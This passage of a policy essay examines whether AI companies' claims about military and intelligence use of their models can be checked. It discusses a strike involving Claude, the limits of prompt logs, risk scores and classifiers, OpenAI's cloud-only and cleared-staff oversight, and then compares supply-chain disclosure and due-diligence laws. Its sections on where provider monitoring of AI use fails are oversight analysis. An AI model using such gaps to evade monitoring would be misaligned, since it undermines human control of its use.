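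Amodei also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. The company's principle was that a human makes the final decision, and he thought it "was obeyed here". Amnesty International USA quotes a firmer version, that "a human made that final call, not Claude". The Next Web objected that someone who doesn't know how the model was used can't know whether the principle was obeyed, which seems right. Amodei was presumably reasoning from how the targeting system is meant to work, with an officer approving each target. That is a good reason to expect that a human decided, but it is not evidence about this strike. His admission that he didn't know how the model was used is more credible than his claim about the principle, since the admission matches what the court found.

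It is also unclear whether the approval involved any real review. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at the same time, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on one target. But the pace explains why Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute worries that human approval could become a "rubber stamp".

Records that would settle the matter may well exist, probably at Palantir and Central Command. They would show which tools contributed to the choice of target, who approved it, and when. As of June, the Pentagon had still not released its investigation, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a bill limiting Hegseth's travel funds until he released it.

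### What a prompt leaves out

Even if Anthropic could read every prompt, it often couldn't tell a permitted use from a barred one. For example, an analyst might ask Claude to translate an intercepted Persian message, which says that a family is moving to a relative's house by the river tonight. A rescue team and someone choosing a target would both want that information. The prompt would be the same in both cases, and people who may never have used Claude would decide later and elsewhere what to do with the translation.

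Anthropic's own rules add to the difficulty. By January 2026 its policy for the Department's platforms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but barred mass surveillance of Americans. A request to summarise the contacts of a person in a file could therefore be allowed or barred depending on that person's nationality, which the file may not mention.

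This problem underlies Shoker's complaint about how companies describe military work. She writes, "The least AIish component of the AI weapons system is the trigger." In 2018 Google called the object-recognition software it supplied to Project Maven, the forerunner of Palantir's system, "non-offensive". The tool in the drone trial turned speech into digital commands, which sounds harmless if one ignores what the commands were for.

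Prompts can still be useful evidence. Some requests are explicit, and a large number of dull ones can reveal what no single one does. One summary of a person's movements could have many innocent explanations, but 200,000 such summaries, all of people in Ohio, could not. Logs should also become more informative as models do more of the work. When Claude acts as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks with little direction, a full log would show which databases it searched and where it sent the results. But in the systems where that matters most, the customer holds the log.

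### Does cloud-only access rule out autonomous weapons?

The main reason OpenAI gave for ruling out autonomous weapons was that they would need the model on board, and the company was supplying models only through the cloud. It also pointed to its cleared staff, who would be "in the loop".

The engineering argument is strong. Radio links fail and enemies jam them, so a drone that relied on a distant data centre to steer it in its last few seconds of flight would be a poor weapon. Large models also need far more computing power than a small drone can carry.

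A weapon doesn't need a large model on board, though. In its last few seconds, a small program can steer it towards a target that a model in the cloud chose ten minutes earlier. Maven already ranks targets and matches weapons to them, with a person approving the result. If the Department removed that person, the system would be autonomous in the sense that worries people, even though the large model still ran in a data centre. So OpenAI's argument is a good reason to think its model won't be inside the missile, but it doesn't show that a human will choose what the missile hits.

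Shoker noticed the same gap in the wording of the red line, which bars using OpenAI's technology to "direct" autonomous weapons. She predicted, from public reporting alone, that the company would accept its models as part of such a system and seek an exception for acceptable uses within it. The drone trial gives her prediction some support. It also shows how narrow the cloud-only promise is, since the promise covers only the models supplied under one contract and anyone can put OpenAI's open models on a machine in the field.

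The cleared staff are harder to assess. The Intercept sued under FOIA and obtained an amended contract, dated 27 February, under which OpenAI engineers will help government employees set up and use the system. The engineers "can be deployed" to combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. An engineer at Central Command might learn more about how officers use a model than any log would show. But the engineer's job is to make the system work for those officers, which would make it awkward to report them.

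Staff would also be able to read only a small share of the traffic. If a command sent 100,000 requests a day (an invented figure) and a reviewer spent one minute on each, reading them all would take about 208 people working eight-hour shifts. Classifiers would have to pick out the few requests that staff read, and they will miss some cases.

The February contract also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The Google and xAI documents released to The Intercept have no such section. OpenAI may therefore have a right to monitor that its rivals lack, which would justify its claim to be better placed than they are, but nobody outside the deal can tell because the section is blacked out.

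### Promises not to look

Providers often promise customers that they will not read their data, or will not keep it. Companies commonly offer business customers terms under which the provider stores no prompts or answers once the model has replied. The two promises protect privacy in similar ways, but a court or an inspector could later open data that the provider kept unread, whereas nobody could examine data that the provider deleted if the customer kept no copy.

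There are good reasons for deletion. Hospitals and law firms could hardly use these services without a promise that their data will be deleted. The case is even stronger for military customers. If a provider stored prompts from a command at war, foreign spies would try very hard to get them, because they would reveal what the command was worried about and what it planned to do next.

After deletion, an AI company would have less to check than Microsoft, which did not open its customer's files but still had storage records to search. A bill for AI use mostly shows how much text went in and out. An army could run up the same bill by rewriting training manuals or profiling a city, so billing records alone would rarely confirm or refute a report of misuse.

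One option is to leave the records with the customer, where an inspector with the right clearance could examine them. The version of Claude built for national security customers does this in a limited way. It records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. They may be the closest thing to an independent record of how the Department used Claude, but their value depends on how long the Department keeps them and whether it also keeps the prompts. A provider has the most influence over these retention terms before it hands over the model, when it could make them conditions of the sale. It has good reason to do so if it also promises the public that the customer won't cross a red line.

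## Have supply-chain disclosure laws produced claims that can be checked?

AI companies choose what to tell the public about their government customers. Manufacturers have had less choice about what they say about their suppliers since 2010, when Congress passed section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) were taking money from mines that produce tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold, which go into phones, cars and jewellery. Section 1502 requires companies to try to find out where their metal came from and publish the answer, but it does not ban buying from those mines. Congress hoped the publicity would reduce the armed groups' income.

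Manufacturers had an easier task than an AI company would have, because they were questioning suppliers who wanted their business, while an AI company would have to question a customer that can stop buying from it. Most of the manufacturers that investigate still cannot say where their metal came from.

### Three steps and an audit

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, wrote the detailed rule in 2012, and companies first filed under it in 2014. *National Association of Manufacturers v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on an industry challenge, describes three steps.

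A company that files reports with the SEC first asks whether any of the four minerals is necessary to a product it makes or pays someone else to make. The rule has no minimum amount, so a trace of tin in the solder counts. If so, the company makes a "reasonable country of origin inquiry", which usually means writing to its suppliers. If it has no reason to think the minerals came from the DRC or a neighbouring country, or if they seem to be scrap, it can file a short form. Otherwise it must investigate their source and chain of custody. If it still has reason to believe they may have come from the region, it files a longer conflict minerals report. The SEC set this threshold low so that companies would not ignore warning signs.

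Under the original design, companies had to submit an independent private-sector audit with the longer report, although for the first few years they could skip it by calling a product's status "undeterminable". *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, explains that the auditor gives an opinion only on whether the company designed its investigation according to a recognised framework and whether it did what it says it did. A company whose tin came from a militia's mine could therefore get a clean opinion if it had searched in the approved way and described the search truthfully.

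### Why smelters became the checkpoint

A phone maker may be many tiers of suppliers away from a mine. One industry source told GAO that a company may deal with about 1,000 suppliers, and that some electronic parts pass back and forth between the same two or three factories. Questions passed along such a chain get lost. But nearly all of the metal has to pass through a smelter or refinery, and the world has a limited number of them. Smelters and refineries are also the last point at which ore from different mines is still separate, and nobody can look at a piece of smelted tin and tell which mines it came from.

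Companies ask their suppliers which smelters they use, and the suppliers ask theirs. An estimated 95% of the companies that filed in 2023 surveyed suppliers, and 93% of those used the same form, the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template, developed by the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body. Companies then compare the smelters named on the forms with a list of smelters that have passed an audit. In the best-known audit programme, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, independent assessors check a smelter's management and buying practices against the programme's standard. About 79% of filers used data from such a programme.

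The smelter also needs evidence about the mines. For tantalum, tin and tungsten, workers at an approved mine put the ore in a bag with a numbered tag, which is used to track the bag to the point of export. An assessor at the smelter mostly sees the resulting paperwork, which GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) describes as open to fraud. The campaign group Global Witness reported in 2022 that the most widely used tagging scheme had let through minerals from unapproved mines, including some that armed groups occupied. A smelter that honestly relied on the tags could therefore pass its audit while using minerals from those mines.

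Information also gets lost on the way back up the chain. Smelters regard their sources as trade secrets, so some audit programmes give their members only a risk category, or a single list of countries for all the smelters they cover. The phone maker learns that a smelter passed, but not where its ore came from. Suppliers often report on everything they sell, not just what they sold to the company asking, so the company may list smelters that never handled its metal. About 43% of filers complained of incomplete or inaccurate replies. Some smelters have left the programmes, arguing that many of their customers do not fall under the American rule.

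Researchers at the University of Lausanne and the refiner Metalor have developed a test for checking where gold was mined. They analyse ore from a mine and build a profile of its composition. A buyer can then compare a shipment with the profile of the mine it supposedly came from. The test could expose a false claim of origin even if all the paperwork was in order.

### What the companies reported

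GAO drew a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings made in 2023, so its estimates are accurate to within about ten percentage points. Nearly every company had made the initial inquiry, and 47% of those that did concluded that their minerals may have come from the DRC or its neighbours. An estimated 94% of filers went on to do due diligence, and none of them could rule out that their minerals came from the region. After due diligence, 62% reported that they could not determine the origin, and 33% still thought the minerals may have come from the region.

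The figure for 2015 filings was 67%, so eight more years of surveys and smelter audits made no difference that a sample of this size can detect. Companies did get somewhat better at determining whether their minerals had financed armed groups, which was Congress's main concern. In 2015, about 97% of those that did due diligence could not tell. By 2023, about 15% could, and all of them reported that their minerals had not.

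None of the 100 companies labelled its products "DRC conflict free", probably in large part because using the label triggers an audit. In 2014, after the court ruling discussed below, SEC staff told companies that they needed an audit only if they chose to use that label. A company can therefore report, without an audit, that its minerals did not benefit armed groups, as long as it avoids the words "DRC conflict free". This gives companies a reason not to make the strongest claim. Only seven of the 1,017 filings in 2023 included an audit.

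The audits have also gone largely unchecked. The law required the Commerce Department to report on their accuracy by January 2013. By July 2016 it had assessed none of the ten that companies filed in 2014 and 2015, and its officials said they lacked the expertise to do so. GAO concluded that Congress had no information on whether the audits were accurate. Commerce later looked at 19 audits from 2016, then stopped, saying it was waiting for the SEC to revise the rule. In February 2026 it again told GAO that it had done nothing further.

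### The right not to condemn oneself

The rule originally required companies to describe certain products as having "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) argued that this violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it.

In April 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down this description but upheld the rest of the rule, including its costs, which the SEC had estimated would initially be $3 billion to $4 billion. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that minerals do not fight wars, and that the label was a metaphor that made a company "confess blood on its hands" even if it disagreed that it was responsible. He also wrote that the government could have compiled its own list of tainted products from companies' filings.

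The court then reconsidered, because in another case its full bench had held that the government may compel factual, uncontroversial statements for reasons other than preventing deception. The D.C. Circuit's *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al* (2015) reached the same result for different reasons. The majority held that the looser test covered only advertising and labels at the point of sale. They added that the label would fail that test anyway, because it was neither purely factual nor uncontroversial and the SEC had not proved that the rule would help anyone in the DRC. Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, comparing the requirement to the ordinary disclosures that issuers of securities make about their products. The full court declined to rehear the case in November 2015, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NAM, Chamber of Commerce, and BRT v. U.S. Securities and Exchange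 Commission*.

These rulings would affect a similar law on AI companies. NAM did not object on free speech grounds to reporting where minerals came from. A law that required AI companies to list their government contracts and the safeguards that apply to each would therefore be easier to defend than one that required them to call a product "not surveillance-free". It could still be challenged, because the 2015 majority also thought that, outside advertising, companies have some right to withhold facts. A company that advertises its red lines may have a weaker claim to that protection, although a court would first have to decide whether a blog post about a contract counts as advertising.

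### A rule that nobody enforces or repeals

The district court entered its final judgment on 3 April 2017. Acting SEC chair Michael Piwowar asked staff to look for new wording that would satisfy the courts, according to Weil's *Conflict Minerals Update* (2017), but the Commission never found any. Later that week, SEC staff announced that they would not recommend action against companies that reported only on their initial inquiry and left out the due diligence. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) says the rule is at a "practical standstill", with the 2017 relief still in effect and companies still required to file.

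Six years after the SEC staff stopped insisting on due diligence, about 94% of filers still did it, and people in the industry told GAO that companies feared losing customers if they stopped. The number of filings fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose slightly. Mergers account for part of the drop, and some companies may also have decided that the SEC was unlikely to pursue them.

Congress may end the rule. FastDemocracy's *HR 7085* (2026) records that the House Financial Services Committee approved a repeal bill by 30 votes to 24 on 22 January 2026. The committee sent it to the full House in March, and The Lobby's *H.R. 7085* (2026) lists passage there as pending, with no recorded vote. The committee's chairman, French Hill, and vice chairman, Bill Huizenga, asked President Trump in a letter dated 2 June to end, narrow or waive the requirements without waiting for the bill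 (House Financial Services Committee, 2026). Trump does not appear to have acted on the request.

The letter argues that the rule drives American firms out of Central Africa and leaves the minerals to China, and that companies have spent $709 million and six million staff hours on it. The D.C. Circuit quoted the same estimate in 2015 as the cost of a single year. Divided among the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014, $709 million is about $540,000 each. Most of their filings reported that the minerals' origin was unknown.

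The president may terminate the requirements once armed groups no longer take part in and profit from the mineral trade. Termination would be hard to justify, because United Nations experts reported in June 2024 that armed groups, including the Rwandan-backed M23, still controlled the trade in one territory of North Kivu, a province in the eastern DRC. The president may also waive the requirements, which would only require finding that the waiver serves national security.

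### Did disclosure help anyone in the DRC?

GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern DRC. It compared territories that the rule was likely to affect with others nearby, from 2004 to 2022, and found that violence had spread around small gold mines. In the average affected territory with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in a given month was between 43% and 95% higher than before the law. Gold is easy to smuggle and melt down, and most of the DRC's gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where the American rule does not apply. Armed groups that could no longer profit easily from tin or tantalum had good reason to fight over gold.

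The SEC objected that GAO was inferring cause from correlation, and I think the objection has some weight. GAO measured the law's effects from July 2010, when Congress passed it, although no company filed until 2014. In September 2010 the DRC's president banned mining in three eastern provinces for half a year, and GAO counted those provinces among the affected territories. Its estimate therefore combines the effects of the ban, of foreign buyers leaving the region, and of the filings. Baik and colleagues (2024), in a study that GAO cites, found that after companies began to file, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, and more likely in those with an average number of gold mines.

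Both results suggest that tracing shifted the armed groups' business toward the metal that was hardest to trace. AI companies' customers can also switch providers, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do after its use of Microsoft's cloud became public.

The rule has had other benefits. Officials in the DRC told GAO that it drew attention to the link between minerals and the war. Tagging schemes now cover mines that nobody used to monitor, and one scheme in the region logged 1,613 alleged incidents in one year, 159 of them serious enough to require immediate attention. A 2020 study found that households near mines with these schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers, although they did not feel safer. In 2023, 42 companies reported on their efforts to trace cobalt, which the law doesn't cover.

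Independent researchers from the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian institute, visited 829 mines in the eastern DRC between January 2021 and April 2023. They found interference by armed groups, army units or criminal networks at 55% of the small gold mines and 35% of those producing the other three minerals. Even the traced minerals therefore carry a substantial risk, which a reader would not learn from a company's statement that its smelters had passed an audit.

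### Modern slavery statements

Laws in California, Britain and Australia make companies publish statements about forced labour in their supply chains. They require less detail than the American minerals rule.

California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 covers retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have worldwide receipts above $100 million. Each must state on its website to what extent, if any, it verifies its supply chains, audits suppliers, asks them to certify their materials, holds its own staff accountable and trains them. It must also disclose whether its audits were independent and unannounced. These requirements produce unusually definite answers, but a company that does none of these things can comply by saying so. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, by asking a court to order a company to publish its disclosure, and the state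 does not publish a list of the companies the law covers.

Section 54 of Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement of what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains, or to state that they have done nothing. A director must sign the statement, but the Act only suggests what it might contain. In 2019 an independent review of the Act for the government reported an estimate that 40% of eligible companies were not complying at all. The review had no exact figure because the government had no list of the companies that had to comply. Ministers could ask a court to order a company to publish, but they never did so in the first five years.

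Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018 requires organisations with revenue of at least A$100 million to submit statements covering set topics, which the government publishes on a public register. As passed, the Act contained no fines. *Paper Promises?* (2022), by the Human Rights Law Centre and its partners, examined the statements of 102 companies that bought from four trades in which investigators had already documented abuse, such as rubber gloves from Malaysia. It found that 77% left out something the law required, 52% did not mention an obvious risk in their own trade, and 27% seemed to be doing something effective about such risks. A follow-up later that year found that companies had not yet carried out more than half of the improvements they had promised in their first statements. In 2023 John McMillan, who reviewed the Act for the government, found no hard evidence that it had meaningfully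 changed the lives of people in modern slavery.

The Australian researchers' method is worth copying. They started from cases of forced labour that others had already established and checked whether the companies closest to them had noticed. This gives a rough measure of how reliably a company's silence about a risk indicates that the risk is absent. Someone could do the same with AI by taking government uses that courts or journalists have documented and reading what the suppliers said about those customers at the time.

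### What made a statement checkable

The most useful entries in the American filings are the names of smelters, because a reader can check them by looking up the smelter on an audit list or asking a competitor that uses it. The Australian register also made checking easier because researchers could find the statements in one place and assess each against the same criteria. GAO could sample 100 filings and count the answers because the rule required companies to answer the same questions, and most companies had sent their suppliers the same form.

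The smelter mattered just as much, because an assessor could go there before the ore was mixed. Its closest equivalent in AI is the company that hosts a model for the government. There are few such hosts, and a prompt passes through them before an officer combines the answer with other intelligence. But a phone maker can insist on buying only from smelters that admit assessors, while an AI company is unlikely to get the Pentagon to move its work to a host that admits them.

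Companies' accounts of their own procedures were much less useful. Most of the manufacturers described a recognised due diligence framework, but 62% still did not know where their minerals came from. A British company can truthfully describe its training and supplier code without saying anything about a particular factory. Similarly, AI companies' statements about government use describe policies, principles and safeguards, but rarely identify the contract, the host, the model version, or the safeguards switched on for that customer. An agency might object to publishing some of those details. The smelters also objected to publishing details, and once the audit programmes had merged their sources into one list, buyers could no longer use it to check a particular shipment.

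## Have due diligence laws and import bans done better?

A company can comply with a disclosure law by reporting that it does not know. Since 2017 legislators have tried stronger measures. France, Germany and the European Union have passed laws that require large companies to look for human rights abuses linked to their business and act on what they find. Courts and regulators there have mostly checked whether companies had a good plan for doing so. The United States bars goods from China's Xinjiang region unless the importer proves that they were made without forced labour. US customs has stopped thousands of shipments under this law, but stopping a shipment does not establish how the goods were made.

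### Causing, contributing and being linked

The European laws take most of their vocabulary from the United Nations Guiding Principles of 2011, which are not binding on companies. Under the Principles, a company causes harm when its own conduct does the harm, as when a factory owner locks the fire exits. It contributes to harm when it helps or pushes someone else to do it, for instance by changing a deadline at such short notice that a supplier can meet it only with forced overtime. It is directly linked to harm when a business partner does the harm and the company's products or services are involved, even if the company did nothing to bring it about.

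A company that causes harm should stop and make amends. One that contributes to harm should end its own part, help to make amends, and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the other party's conduct. One that is only linked to it need not make amends, but it should use its leverage, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

The Principles count states among a company's business relationships, so an AI company can be linked to what a government customer does. If an army used an ordinary commercial model to pick out protesters, the provider would probably be linked to the harm, and it would have contributed to the harm if its engineers had adapted the system for that job. Microsoft's engineers reportedly helped build a separate area of Azure for Unit 8200, so if the area held what the journalists described, Microsoft may have contributed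 to harm.

Companies should "know and show" that they respect human rights by carrying out due diligence and publishing enough for outsiders to judge whether their response was adequate, within the limits of legitimate commercial secrecy. Anthropic could do neither for a classified network whose prompts it could not see.

### France: from the plan to the harm

France's duty of vigilance law of 27 March 2017 covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. Each must publish and carry out a vigilance plan. The plan must include a map of the risks, regular assessments of subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, measures to reduce the risks, a way for people to report concerns, and a system for monitoring results. Anyone with a legitimate interest can send the company a formal notice and, if it has not complied after three months, ask a court to order compliance.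 Under a separate article, the company must pay for harm that compliance would have prevented.

La Poste, the French postal operator, was the first company to lose on the merits. The union Sud PTT had sued it over undocumented workers. A Paris court ordered La Poste to improve its plan in December 2023, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the order on 17 June 2025. According to Gide's *First judgment on the merits based on the French “duty of vigilance”*, the appeal court found the risk map too general to show which dangers were most serious. La Poste assessed its suppliers through questionnaires, document checks and site visits, but had not based those assessments on the risks. It also published a table of many indicators with no clear connection to the harm the company was supposed to prevent.

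The fourth defect was that La Poste could not prove it had designed the alarm system together with the unions, as the law requires. The court put the burden of proof on the company, which could show invitations and documents it had sent but no minutes of the meetings.

The judges examined the plan and how La Poste had prepared it, and did not have to decide whether a particular subcontractor had abused a particular worker. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *La Poste lawsuit (re undocumented workers in subsidiaries, France)*, La Poste paid no financial penalty because it had already begun improving the plan. The trial court also refused to make La Poste publish its list of subcontractors and suppliers, which it treated as a trade secret, so Sud PTT got a better plan but not the information it would need to check whether the plan was working.

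In March 2026 the same Paris court went further in a case against the cosmetics maker Yves Rocher, verifying an outcome and tracing it to a gap in the company's plan. A Turkish subsidiary had dismissed workers in 2018 after they joined a union. According to the court's own summary, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l'affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (2026), the plans for 2017 and 2018 covered the group's suppliers but contained no analysis of its subsidiaries. The court found that the subsidiary had dismissed the workers because of their union membership, and that a plan that took the risk seriously would have prevented the dismissals.

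Yves Rocher argued that it had responded to the crisis at once, with an action plan in June 2018, but the court took this as an admission that the company had the power to intervene. Flichy Grangé's *Groundbreaking ruling on France’s Duty of Vigilance law* (2026) describes the damages as the first awarded under the law. Of the 81 former employees who sued, 72 had already accepted a settlement, and the other nine received only €8,000 between them, eight years after losing their jobs. The union received €40,000. The workers could prove their case because, unlike most people under surveillance, they knew who had harmed them and when.

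### Does the French law reach customers?

The French statute names subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers, but not customers. A 2026 judgment against the oil and gas group TotalEnergies nevertheless covered what customers do with a product. TotalEnergies had left out of its plan the greenhouse gases that customers release when they burn its fuel. In its *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026), the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris held that these emissions result from the group's own activity, because extracting, refining and selling a barrel of oil inevitably leads to someone burning it. The court gave TotalEnergies six months to add the emissions to its risk map, along with measures to address them. The company has appealed, but the order applies in the meantime, and the court will return to the case on 21 January 2027.

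The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *TotalEnergies* (2026) suggests that the reasoning could extend to any company whose customers produce large emissions with its products. It is harder to extend to AI because a model's effect depends on the customer, while a barrel of oil has the same effect whoever buys it. A claimant would do better to focus on a particular customer, arguing for example that surveillance is a foreseeable use when the buyer is a signals intelligence unit.

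The court also said that it can check whether a company's measures are reasonable, concrete and consistent with the risk map, and whether the company carries them out, but that it cannot dictate detailed measures or set a target. By analogy, a French judge might order an AI company to list military surveillance as a risk and describe its safeguards, but could not tell it which safeguards to use.

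The French case closest to an AI company's position never reached judgment. IDEMIA, a French maker of biometric technology, signed a contract in 2018 or 2019 to supply Kenya's government with equipment for a national digital identity system. Kenyan and European campaigners argued that the system could exclude already marginalised people. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenyan NGOs and IDEMIA settle over digital ID systems human rights risks* reports that they also complained that IDEMIA's plan would not stop governments from diverting its products to abusive uses.

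The NGOs took IDEMIA to court in July 2022 and settled after mediation, when IDEMIA agreed to improve its vigilance plan. A legal officer of the Kenya Human Rights Commission called the agreement "still far from what we hoped for" in the commission's *NGOs and IDEMIA agree to vigilance plan improvements in settlement*. The case, brought under French law, led a supplier to discuss a government customer with the people affected, a result few other laws have produced. It left open whether the French law requires a supplier to answer for that customer's conduct.

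### Germany's regulator

Germany relies on a regulator rather than lawsuits to enforce its Supply Chain Act, which took effect in January 2023. The act requires companies to look for risks in their own operations and among their suppliers, set up a complaints system, and respond to violations. The regulator, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), can demand documents, enter premises and impose fines.

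BAFA began 492 routine checks in 2023 and 851 in 2024, and it reported that most of the companies it checked in 2024 were carrying out their duties well or very well. But the Bundestag's *Position der Bundesregierung zum Lieferkettengesetz* (2025), which gives the government's answers to opposition questions, shows that little of this work went beyond paperwork. By October 2025 BAFA had never used its power to enter a company's premises. It had issued one formal order, to a transport firm, in a check on who was responsible for compliance and how the firm handled complaints. It held 1,437 company reports and was not reviewing them.

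Complaints from outside could have compensated for this, because they start with harm rather than paperwork. BAFA had received 557, but 76% had nothing to do with the law's duties or concerned companies that the law did not cover. The complaints it pursued had led to no orders or fines. The Left party, which asked the questions, blamed secrecy: the government publishes no list of the 5,200 or so companies covered, and those companies need not name their suppliers, so a worker abroad may not know which German company to complain about. The government denied that this prevents anyone from complaining.

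The questions also described a complaint by five Palestinians who said they had lost land in the West Bank. According to the Left, BAFA rejected it because they had not submitted powers of attorney signed with their names. The government replied that BAFA must know who is complaining but can black out parts of the file. People who accuse an intelligence agency of spying on them would have similar reasons to want anonymity.

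The government has since cut enforcement back without waiting for parliament to change the law. In September 2025 the economics ministry told BAFA to stop reviewing reports and to impose fines only for serious accusations. The Bundestag's *Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2026), another set of government answers, reports that BAFA opened 308 checks under its 2025 plan, after expecting to carry out about 1,100. In the first five months of 2026 it opened 13, all in response to tips. Of the 101 posts meant for this work, 40 had someone working on the law. Another 43 people were doing other jobs, 19 of them on subsidies for electric cars.

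BAFA completed 164 routine checks in those five months, most of them presumably opened earlier, and found in 14 that the company had broken the law. The government says BAFA is fully meeting its legal duties. *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*, a report by the public broadcaster's ZDFheute, quotes an internal letter in which the ministry welcomed the use of the supply-chain staff elsewhere. As of 19 August 2026 the Bundestag had not voted on the amendment, which would abolish the reporting duty retroactively. The amendment would also abolish nine of the thirteen offences, according to *Immediate Relief for Companies under the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act* by the German chamber of auditors (WPK).

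Some companies have relaxed as well, cutting posts and suspending measures because they expected a weaker law, according to Germanwatch and Misereor's *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz?* (2026). Both organisations campaign for strict rules, and they relied on 21 interviews, so the report shows that some companies did this but not how many. Under the American minerals rule, by contrast, most companies kept up their due diligence when enforcement lapsed.

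### What is left of the EU directive

The EU adopted its own Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024, then cut it back before it applied to any company. The amendments took effect on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the rules into national law, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). Companies must comply from 2029.

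The directive now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. Foreign companies are covered if their EU turnover exceeds €1.5 billion, regardless of headcount, so a large American cloud or AI company could qualify. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD Omnibus* cites a count by the Dutch research group SOMO of 2,907 covered companies in 1,447 corporate groups. The change would be drastic in Germany, where the Federal Statistical Office estimated that about 150 companies would meet these thresholds, and the governing coalition agreed in July to adopt the EU rules unchanged (van Rinsum 2026, *Reformpaket der Koalition*). Van Rinsum notes that the directive also contains a clause meant to stop countries from weakening their existing laws.

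Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The original directive would also have let victims sue under a common European rule, but liability now depends mainly on each country's own law, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*. Law firms disagree about whether the EU has to reconsider this. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) reports that the review requirement has been removed, while Noerr's *CSDDD Amending Directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union* reports that there is a new review clause.

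Even a strict version would have told the public little about government use of AI, because the directive covers only a company's "chain of activities", which excludes what customers do with a product after delivery. Upstream, the chain includes partners' work on both goods and services, from design and raw materials to completion. Downstream, it includes only partners' activities "related to the distribution, transport and storage of a product of that company", and only when done for the company or on its behalf.

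The directive also does not cover the distribution, transport and storage of weapons, or of goods under the EU's export controls, "once the export of the product is authorised". It leaves those activities to the state's licensing system.

The word "product" leaves another gap for AI companies, since a model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service. It is also hard to describe an integrator that sells to an army as distributing on the AI company's behalf. The best remaining argument is that due diligence covers a company's own operations as well as its partners'. If the company's engineers help a military customer set up a system, that work is arguably part of the company's own operations, whatever the customer later does with the system.

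### The OECD's guidance on AI

The Guiding Principles' idea that a company can be linked to harm a customer causes remains in voluntary standards. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, explains in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* how companies that develop or use AI can apply its general guidelines for multinational enterprises. Since 2023 those guidelines have counted the buyers and users of a company's products as business relationships, and they also count state bodies directly linked to its business. An AI company that follows them should therefore extend its due diligence to government customers, including a defence ministry.

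OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* calls the guidance useful but criticizes it for failing to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment. OECD Watch is a network of civil society groups that lobbied for a stronger text. The guidance carries no penalty. Anyone can complain to a national contact point, an office that each participating government runs to mediate disputes under the OECD's guidelines, but it cannot order a company or an army to open its records.

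### Guilty until proved otherwise

The United States took a different approach to goods from Xinjiang, the region in western China where the state has detained Uyghurs and other minorities and put them to work. Independent auditors cannot work freely there, so nobody could reliably check individual factories. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, bars imports of any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by companies on a government list, on the presumption that they involved forced labour.

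An importer whose shipment Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has stopped can respond in two ways. It can argue that the law does not apply by tracing every input to show that none came from Xinjiang or a listed company. Or it can accept that the law applies and show that the goods were made without forced labour. According to CBP's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Statistics*, the presumption of forced labour stands unless the evidence against it is "clear and convincing", a higher standard in American law than more likely than not.

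By early 2026 CBP had reviewed more than 18,000 shipments worth $3.81 billion, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). In the year to September 2025 CBP stopped about 7,325, over 50% more than the year before, and released only about 6.5% of them. Releases used to be much more common. Kharon's *CBP Releases Latest Figures on Forced Labor Enforcement* reported in late 2023 that CBP had released about 2,700 of some 6,000 shipments and refused about 2,500. CBP's published figures do not separate importers who traced their inputs from those who overcame the presumption, so they do not show whether anyone has ever proved that a Xinjiang factory was free of forced labour.

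Enforcement has been uneven. The Capitol Forum's *Trump's U.S. Customs Border Patrol Reduced Policing Forced Labor Violations* found that stops between March and July were 40% lower than a year earlier, so the annual peak probably came from a surge before March 2025. Holland & Knight (2026) gives a much higher count of 17,651 detentions between October 2024 and April 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the running total of just over 18,000 from June 2022 to January 2026.

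A low release rate does not mean that forced labour tainted the other 93% or so. Some cases may still be open, and an importer may find it cheaper to send a shipment elsewhere than to document a long supply chain. CBP can verify whether the importer's records of origin are convincing. It does not establish how anyone treated the workers, and the law was written not to require this.

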